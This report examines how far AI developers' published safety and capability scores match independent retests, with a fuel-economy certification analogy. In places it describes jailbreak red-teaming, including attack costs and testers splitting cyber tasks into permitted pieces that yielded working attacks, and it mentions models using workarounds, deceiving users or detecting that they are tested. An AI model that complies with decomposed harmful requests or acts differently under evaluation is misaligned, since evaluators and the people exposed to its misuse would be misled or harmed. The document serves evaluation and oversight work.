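# How far AI developers' own safety results can be trusted without independent retesting: evidence from AI evaluation and vehicle certification

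## What is a developer-reported safety result, and what does retesting it involve?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Other companies read system cards when they choose a model to build on, and governments use them to judge how people might misuse a model. The developer usually runs most of the tests itself. A developer-reported result is a test result that the model's own developer produced and published. An independent retest is a measurement of the same property by a party that the developer neither runs nor directs. Car buyers have long been in a similar position. Official fuel figures come from tests that carmakers run or pay for, and for more than twenty years outsiders have compared those figures with the fuel cars use on the road.

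Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose language model released in September, contains a typical safety result. Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. That share was 94.67% (±0.73 points) through the API, the interface other firms' software uses to call the model, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site. The model was the same in both settings, but the chat site adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that precede each conversation. About one harmful request in 19 got some help in the API test, compared with about one in 213 on the chat site. Of the five Claude models Anthropic compared, Fable 5.1 had the worst score on the API but came within a hundredth of a point of the best on the chat site.

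To check the 94.67% figure, an outsider would need the prompts, the rule for grading replies, the same version of the test, and the model without its production safeguards. In one test, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic counts such procedural detail against the model even when the reply discourages drug use, but a laxer grader might let it pass. The test version matters because Anthropic updates the test between releases, which changes older models' scores. Anthropic also ran these tests with its production safeguards off, including automatic monitors that work while the model answers. An ordinary customer cannot switch those off, so they would be testing the model and its safeguards together.

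Retesters must take care to identify exactly which system they are testing. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common way to report flaws in AI systems, that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, an API and other firms' products. Most of the reporting forms they surveyed identify the system only by the model's name. Retesters also have little time before a model is replaced. Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a ten-week retest of Fable 5.1 would have produced a result for a superseded model.

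### Capability, refusal and alignment

A dangerous-capability score measures what a model could do for someone who meant harm, with its refusals removed as far as possible. Anthropic took most of these measurements on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks on planning how to obtain a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. In a test on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, it wrote a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts. Because a model that refuses a question gets no marks even if it knows the answer, Anthropic took several of the biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had its harmlessness safeguards removed but still sometimes refused.

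Refusal and jailbreak rates describe how a model behaves when someone asks for harmful help, either plainly or with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the refusal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The origin of the prompts affects this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed jailbreak set came from attacker models instructed to break past GPT models, so low scores for those older models are expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which makes them a fair test of whether the new resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

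A refusal rate per attempt can also overstate how well a model resists a persistent attacker. OpenAI therefore runs a second jailbreak test in which the attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. If a model independently resisted each attempt with probability p, it would pass with probability pⁿ, which is 37% for p = 0.99 and n = 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation shows how a model that refuses 99% of attempts can still fail against a persistent attacker more often than not.

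A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so developers also publish how often it refuses harmless requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests on the API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai, where the system prompt made it safer but slightly less useful.

Alignment tests look for bad conduct that nobody requested, such as deceiving the user, exceeding the limits of a task or evading supervision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* includes a test with a broken search tool, listed under deceptive interactions with users, and another with a honeypot, which is bait that the model should leave alone. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Six days after publication, the company cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish that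 the model is reliable in other settings. Alignment results are the hardest to check, because the behaviour is rare (Anthropic found certain workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored) and because a model may detect that it is being tested.

A model looks safer than it is when a capability score is too low, a refusal rate is too high, or an alignment test counts too few bad acts. Lack of effort by the tester pushes all three results in that direction, even if no one intends it. A tester who gives a model poor tools and little computing time will see less capability than the model has, one who writes weak jailbreaks will see more refusals than a determined attacker would, and one who looks at few situations will see little misconduct.

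### Who does the testing, and what they do

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. In contracted testing, an outside organisation tests the model under an agreement with the developer. One such firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and reported 11 possible breaks. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic judged that one was a use its policy permits and that in the other ten the testers had split the job into pieces that were each allowed. Four of those ten did end in a working attack, with a weaker model's help. The card gives readers Anthropic's assessment of the outside firm's findings.

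Independent testing requires that the developer neither run nor direct the work, but the degree of independence varies. The most independent testers use the same product as everyone else. They have no obligations to the developer, but they cannot remove the product's safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers of the earlier Claude Fable 5 found that the model refused many questions or passed them to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure. Neither set measures Fable 5's biology knowledge, and anyone who read the second as a measure of dangerous capabilities would conclude that the model was nearly harmless.

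Testers with privileged access avoid that problem, but they depend on the developer for the access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such assessment. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received several variants of an OpenAI model, some with safeguards disabled, on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later. It asked the model for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. An early variant with the outer classifiers off rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer layer of protection had been hiding a fault in an inner one. Retesting before release can therefore correct a fault before the developer publishes its results, and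 a reader who compared only the final numbers would not see the improvement.

Outsiders can check a developer's result in quite different ways. One is to repeat the developer's test with the same prompts, model version and harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and scores the answers). This can catch mistakes in how the test was run. OpenAI corrected its published scores for Astra on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test, and someone rerunning it from the description might have found the fault. But a repeat has the same flaws as the original test. Anthropic doubts that its test on evading DNA screening shows much about whether the resulting designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test. Repeating that test perfectly would reproduce the score without resolving the doubt.

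Designing a new test avoids this problem. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), academic researchers ran their own safety tests on models from several companies. This allows a comparison that separate system cards do not, because OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own prompts and grade by their own policies. But a difference between the new result and the developer's is hard to interpret. If a new test yields 90% where the developer reported 98%, the developer may have made a mistake, or the new questions may be harder.

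The remaining job is to review the developer's evidence without running any tests. For some conclusions, there is little else to do. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon, based partly on the opinions of experts who had worked with the model. Two of the chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third rated it zero. Rerunning the tests would not settle how to weigh those opinions, but a reviewer with the transcripts could judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Anthropic's card has a section for Claude's review of the alignment assessment, but that review can hardly count as independent.

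### How a car gets its official figure

Before a new car model goes on sale in the European Union, an authority in one of the member states has to certify it, a procedure called type approval. The maker provides an early example. Technicians fix it in place with its driven wheels on rollers that imitate the resistance of the road and the air, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The maker runs this test itself or pays a testing company to run it. If the authority is satisfied with the results, it accepts the emissions figure, which is then used in brochures and tax tables. The present test, the Worldwide harmonised Light-duty vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), replaced an older one, the NEDC, from 2017. The European Environment Agency says the test is meant to represent real driving and to make vehicles comparable. These aims conflict somewhat,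 because comparing vehicles requires a fixed pattern of speeds, which every engineer knows in advance.

Carmakers, like AI developers, know their product far better than anyone else, have a financial stake in the test result, and produce the figure that others rely on. But cars, unlike AI, have a long record of performance after testing. Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have been required to have an on-board fuel meter (OBFCM), which records actual fuel use and distance. The European Commission subtracts the official figure from the metered one and calls the difference the "real-world gap". Its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans from 58 manufacturers.

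### Splitting the gap

A single gap of this kind mixes two possible faults. Let R be the value that the maker reports, T the value that an outsider gets by repeating the same test, and D the value in ordinary use. Then

D − R = (T − R) + (D − T)

The term T − R is the replication gap, which is the difference in results when someone else runs the same test. The term D − T is the test-to-use gap, which is the difference between the result of a correctly run test and what happens in actual use. T cancels out, so the equation holds for any numbers. It is useful because it separates two faults that need different remedies.

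A hypothetical car has an official fuel consumption of 5.0 litres per 100 km. An outside laboratory repeats the test and measures 5.3, but the car uses 6.2 on the road. The total gap of 1.2 litres consists of a replication gap of 0.3, between the two tests, and a test-to-use gap of 0.9, between the repeated test and road use. Stricter supervision of the laboratories could close the replication gap, but reducing the test-to-use gap would require a different test.

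The same calculation applies to an invented AI model, but with the signs reversed because a higher refusal rate is better. Suppose the developer reports that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests, an outsider repeating the test finds 95%, and the rate in use is 89%. The total gap is −9 percentage points, with −3 between the developer's result and the repeat test and −6 between the repeat test and use. The scale is clearer in terms of failures, since the model lets through 2 in every 100 harmful requests according to the developer, 5 in the repeat test and 11 in use.

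Real results are harder to interpret than the invented example. If Anthropic's margin of 0.73 points is an ordinary 95% interval, and an outsider drew a fresh set of prompts of the same size, chance alone could put the two results about a point apart, so a replication gap of half a point could easily be chance. Parts of the total gap can also cancel out. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmark from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. A model should do better in ordinary use than on a test that hard. If the invented model's rate in use had been 98%, the total gap would have been zero, and anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the 3 points that the developer could not account for.

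D is the weak point when the equation is applied to AI instead of cars. A meter can measure how much petrol a car uses, and a litre is the same whoever burns it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure harmful answers, and the average over all users is often the wrong quantity to measure. For a dangerous-capability score, "use" means what a capable person who wants to cause harm could get out of the model. There may be very few such people, and they have good reason to avoid showing up in the data.

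## How closely do AI developers' scores match independent measurements?

The replication gap is easier to measure than behaviour in use, because an outsider only has to rerun the developer's test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests new models, reran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on models from eight companies. For each company, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared the published score with its own.

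| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
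| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another tester that the company endorsed. The other seven scores are the developers' own.

Epoch divided each difference between a developer's score and its own by the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. It then checked whether the result was larger than chance would produce one time in 20. None came close, and the largest difference, for Llama 4 Maverick, was exactly one standard error. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores match its own closely and that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign of majority voting, in which a developer asks the model each question many times and counts only the most common answer.

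This test could only have detected a large exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.7 points, which is typical of the eight, a published score must differ from Epoch's by more than 5 points for the difference to be significant. The test would still miss an exaggeration of that size about half the time, because Epoch's own measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. It would detect an exaggeration of about 7.5 points, or 15 questions out of 198, four times in five.

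Averaging the differences across all seven models makes a consistent bias easier to detect. The self-reported scores exceed Epoch's by an average of 1.1 points, or about two questions. If the seven errors are independent, the standard error of that average is 1.0 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Six of the seven scores are above Epoch's. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more would be above it one time in 16. Neither result establishes that developers inflate their scores, but a general habit of adding two or three points would also fit these numbers.

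The errors may well not be independent. All the models answered the same questions in Epoch's own set-up, so if Epoch's prompt lowered every model's score by a point, every difference in the table would be a point too high and averaging would not remove the bias. Epoch acknowledges that it could not detect a bias of this kind in its own method. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the average would be 2.7, and an excess of 1.1 could easily be due to chance. However, Epoch's standard errors may be too large for this comparison. They are about the size expected from chance in which 198 questions were chosen, but the developers used the same questions, so much of that variation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A consistent excess of one point would then be harder to attribute to chance.

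A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which tests to report, even if the scores are accurate. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It reran GPQA Diamond to check its own set-up and reproduced DeepSeek's score. V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, on the nine tests CAISI had fixed in advance. V4 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%) but scored well below it on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%) and a private programming test (44% against 60%).

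CAISI has interests of its own. It is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST, the commerce secretary responded to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by declaring that "American AI dominates". Choosing the tests in advance gives some protection against bias, since CAISI could not then drop those on which V4 did well.

### Comparing thousands of published scores

A developer's score and an independent one rarely exist for the same model and benchmark, or standard test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled a much larger sample than Epoch's, with 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. That party is often someone other than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 383 of 401 models had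 only third-party scores, six had only the developer's and 12 had both.

How often the parties disagree depends heavily on what one counts. Reuel and colleagues count two scores as disagreeing when they differ by more than 5% of the benchmark's scale, which is 5 points on a test marked out of 100. Several parties reported scores for 1.8% of pairings, or about 900, and 7.2% of those, or roughly 65, contained a disagreement. But one pairing can include several metrics, such as overall accuracy and the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, and the parties may have reported different ones. When the researchers counted only groups in which more than one organisation had scored the same metric, 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) disagreed. Those groups can cover at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairings, so the 7.2% figure probably includes many pairings as agreements even though they had no comparable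 scores.

The higher figure is not a safe general rate either, because the 181 groups must leave out many comparisons in which the scores agreed. On MMLU-Pro alone, 166 models had scores from two or more organisations, and only six showed a disagreement. If the 181 groups included all 166, the remaining 15 could not account for the other 88 disagreements.

A disagreement also doesn't show that a developer inflated its score. The flag records the size of the difference, not which party reported the higher score. Some disagreements don't involve a developer's score. For example, Hugging Face gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model. The software that matches names from different sources can also create false disagreements by merging two different benchmarks. In the researchers'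 own check, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Two honest runs with independent standard errors of 2.7 points each would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five.

Missing test settings make it hard to tell these explanations apart. For 96.5% of results, Reuel and colleagues could not find the minimum set of settings needed for a rerun. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, was missing from 93.9% of results, and maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. These percentages describe database entries, which may omit settings that developers reported in footnotes.

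*Evaluation Cards* relies on automatically collected data, but *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, found similar results. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, which may have used different test conditions. Only eight reran the competing models in a single set-up, so a new model's reported lead over its rivals may partly reflect differences in testing.

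Even a developer's own score can be hard to establish. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. The first copies gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. A copy from later that afternoon gave 2%, and by the next evening the figure was 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, test harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Reuel and another Stanford researcher pointed out that the system card did not state how many questions the hallucination test contained.

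An independent tester may also get different scores for the same model, depending on the harness used. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzle tests for AI, found that Astra scored 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. OpenAI's published score of 99.99% is almost the same as the higher figure but about 37 points above the lower one.

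### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch developed with expert mathematicians. The next-best model had solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch reported that the model had solved about 10% in its own test.

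OpenAI had given some warning in December, when its research chief, Mark Chen, said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana reported that the December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's later figure. So both numbers were public from the start, though the announcement featured the higher one.

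The released model was also a different one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) is good evidence of how much this matters, because the foundation had tested both versions itself. OpenAI told the foundation that the public o3 was a separate model, adjusted for chat and product use, and that customers could not buy as much computing per answer as the December version had used. On the foundation's first puzzle test, the December version scored 76% at its low setting and 88% at its high one, while the public version scored 41% at low and 53% at medium. The comparison is imperfect because "low" did not mean the same amount of computing for both, and OpenAI said it had trained the earlier version on 75% of the test's dataset. Still, given a 35-point drop between the two versions on the same test, the fall from 25% to 10% on FrontierMath can be explained without dishonesty.

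OpenAI may also have used different questions, the 180 problems in the November 2024 edition, whereas Epoch used 290 from February 2025. This cannot account for the whole difference if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If o3 solved 25% of the original 180, it solved 45 problems. Even if it had failed all 110 new problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. A score of 10% means that it solved only about 29, so the model, the computing time or the harness must have made a difference too.

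The 15 points are not strictly a replication gap, because Epoch tested a different model on different questions and could not copy OpenAI's set-up. It had met the same difficulty with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI had reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch suggested several possible causes for its different result and added, "We lack full insight into their methods." Epoch's 10% was still the more useful number for a customer, because it was the score of the model on sale.

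OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation at the time, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. The Decoder reported that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training its models on the material. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to this, but the 50 withheld solutions offer a partial test, since it would be suspicious if a model did much better on the other problems. Despite the funding, Epoch published a score far below OpenAI's.

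Both scores also depended on an unreliable answer key. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, cited known uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% as a precaution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. It is unclear how much these errors affected o3's scores, because an error matters only if it changes whether an answer counts as correct.

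The hardest tier now has 41 private problems, so each answer changes the score by about 2.4 percentage points. According to Forlini, who followed changes to OpenAI's announcement, the company first gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on this tier, then 78%, then 83%. Those percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

### Reruns of safety results

All these comparisons concern capability, where a developer usually benefits from a high score. When the capability is dangerous, the developer has a commercial interest in a low score, which makes a release easier to justify. Close agreement on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a developer's biological-risk score. In the o3 case, someone who wanted to know what the model could do for a well-funded attacker would have learned more from OpenAI's 25%, obtained with heavy computing, than from Epoch's 10%.

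Nobody appears to have published a table like Epoch's for safety, comparing developers' refusal, jailbreak or biological-risk scores with outsiders' results on the same tests. *Evaluation Cards* reports that developers were the only source for just 0.8% of the pairings on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of models acting as agents. However, an outside score cannot be used to check a developer that reported a different test, and the refusal tests in system cards often use the company's own prompts.

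xAI, which makes the Grok models, is an example. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 7% of harmful requests in its thinking mode and 5% in its non-thinking mode, with a separate model as the grader. When xAI added a jailbreak to the requests, the rates were lower, at 2% and 0%. That is surprising, since a jailbreak is supposed to make a model more willing to answer. An outsider cannot investigate, because the prompts are internal. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the same test as several thousand prompts in six languages. xAI also used AgentHarm, a published set of harmful tasks for AI agents, which outsiders can run. They would have to match the mode, since Grok 4.1's answer rate on it was 14% with thinking and 4% without.

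xAI and an outside tester both found that the earlier Grok 4 was safer with a suitable system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused far more harmful requests when xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt. The security firm SplxAI tried more than 1,000 attack scenarios and, as CyberScoop reported, found Grok 4 very easy to jailbreak without a system prompt and safer with a good one. SplxAI used its own attacks, so its results cannot confirm or correct xAI's percentages.

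The most systematic outside comparison of safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also used new attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, using software that combined known jailbreak techniques into many different attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to find universal jailbreaks in every field and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000.

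These costs cannot be compared directly with a refusal rate, but they suggest that a low answer rate in a developer's own jailbreak test offers limited reassurance. However, the 2% that xAI reported was for an older model than the one FAR.AI broke. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks secret, which protects the models but makes its work harder to repeat. The industry consortium MLCommons ran a jailbreak test on products from leading vendors and removed the names from the results. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* shows that no system earned the top safety grade, but without the names, readers cannot compare any grade with a developer's claim.

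Refusals interfere with independent tests in biology, as they did when Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5. SecureBio had to correct for them when it compared a pre-release model with others on its tests of pathology and molecular biology, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Gaps in developers' reports also make their own biology tests difficult to repeat. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard and found that all of them were weak on examples of the test material and on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing time used to bring out what a model can do.

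Government institutes have also mostly run their own tests. CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks and reported security weaknesses in the DeepSeek models. The results rank the models against one another but don't show whether any developer's published safety score was correct.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in simulated computer networks. An early version stalled partway through one simulation. About a month later, the institute found that a newer version under the same name completed one network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A retester who knew only the model's name could have obtained either result. The networks in the early tests had no active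 defenders, and according to The Decoder, the institute cautioned that the results could not show whether the model would break into a well-defended system. The results support Anthropic's general claim that the model is a capable hacker, but the tests did not recheck any score that Anthropic had published.

More independent reruns may exist than the public knows about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. On some subjects, developers publish no score to check. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers report least where bad results could damage their reputation or attract regulators, and that independent researchers often supply the most thorough analyses of bias and sensitive content.

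## Why do reported and independent results for the same AI model differ?

Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model, make no mistakes and still get different scores, because each has to decide how to word the prompt, which tools the model may use and how long it may work.

### Elicitation and harness

On simple tests, the set-up has little effect on scores. Epoch AI found that almost every organisation words the prompt for GPQA Diamond differently. When it varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same variation as between repeated runs with identical settings. Tests of agents, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are more sensitive. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, changing only the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) changed scores by up to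 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardware also affects scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an Anthropic engineering post, reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

Technical faults in independent testing usually lower a model's score, because they can easily turn a correct answer into a wrong one but hardly ever do the reverse. Epoch ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts cut answers short or returned error messages, which Epoch counted as wrong answers. Hosts handled a newly released model noticeably worse than an established one, and new models are the ones independent testers most want to test quickly. An independent score below the developer's may therefore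 be due to faults in how the tester accessed the model.

The computing budget can have a larger effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than most published tests allow. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, so a token limit restricts how long it can work. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The gain was only 0.3 points on HealthBench and on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test, whose usual limit is already as high as 16 million.

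The two large gains are rough averages, since they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The rules were also generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. How realistic the feedback is depends on the danger. People usually find out quickly whether an attack on a computer system worked, but they may not find out for weeks that an answer about a pathogen was wrong.

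The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and colleagues work, has measured the same effect on hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. The paper expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest ones first. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget, so a tester who keeps the old limit will underestimate how fast hacking ability is growing.

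When the ability is dangerous, weak elicitation makes the model look safer. A tester using 2.5 million tokens per task would report a two-hour horizon, while a well-funded attacker could get a 14-hour horizon from the same model. The developer benefits from a low score here, so it has little reason to spend weeks improving its harness, as it might to raise a coding score.

### Different versions, with and without safeguards

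A model's name often covers several versions. OpenAI, for example, announced FrontierMath results for a version of o3 that it never released to customers. The same problem affects comparisons with rivals. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), found that Anthropic had compared its new Claude 3 Opus with accurate scores for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had published a year earlier. But GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and improved version, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both models.

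For safety results, the most important difference between versions is whether the safeguards are on. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses 90% of them, whether or not it knows the answer. It scores 8% with refusals and 80% without them. The 8% score applies to ordinary users, and the 80% score to someone who has found a reliable jailbreak or stolen the model.

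In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) found that companies rarely reported results for both the model without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and the model with them ("post-mitigation").

| Developer and model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
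| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without refusal rates |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | A basic test only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | Unclear, one sentence | Unclear, one sentence |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No | No |

This describes practice up to early 2025, and some developers have since changed. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 contains both kinds of result. The label "safeguards off" also needs checking. Meta described some cybersecurity tests of Llama as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal" or say how often the version with that label refused requests.

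FAR.AI's experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen and colleagues, 2025) shows why a reader needs both a model's knowledge score and its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to unprotected models, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the mild questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the mild questions right. With only one of the two measures, o1 would have looked level with either GPT-4o (on knowledge) or Gemini (on compliance).

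In early 2025, outside testers mostly had access only to the product with its safeguards in place. Some now get more access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version. METR does not define the term, but it presumably means a version with fewer safeguards.

### Choosing the best result

A developer can report a real measurement of the right model and still overstate its ability, if it measured several times and published the best result. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, about the size of the standard errors that Epoch AI gives for GPQA Diamond. One variant's error is as likely to be negative as positive, but the largest of ten errors is negative only if all ten are, which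 happens about once in a thousand times. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the largest of the ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero:

1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6 points

The published score is therefore 4.6 points higher, on average, than a fresh test of the same variant would give. This excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.7 points for the better of two to about 6 for the best of 27.

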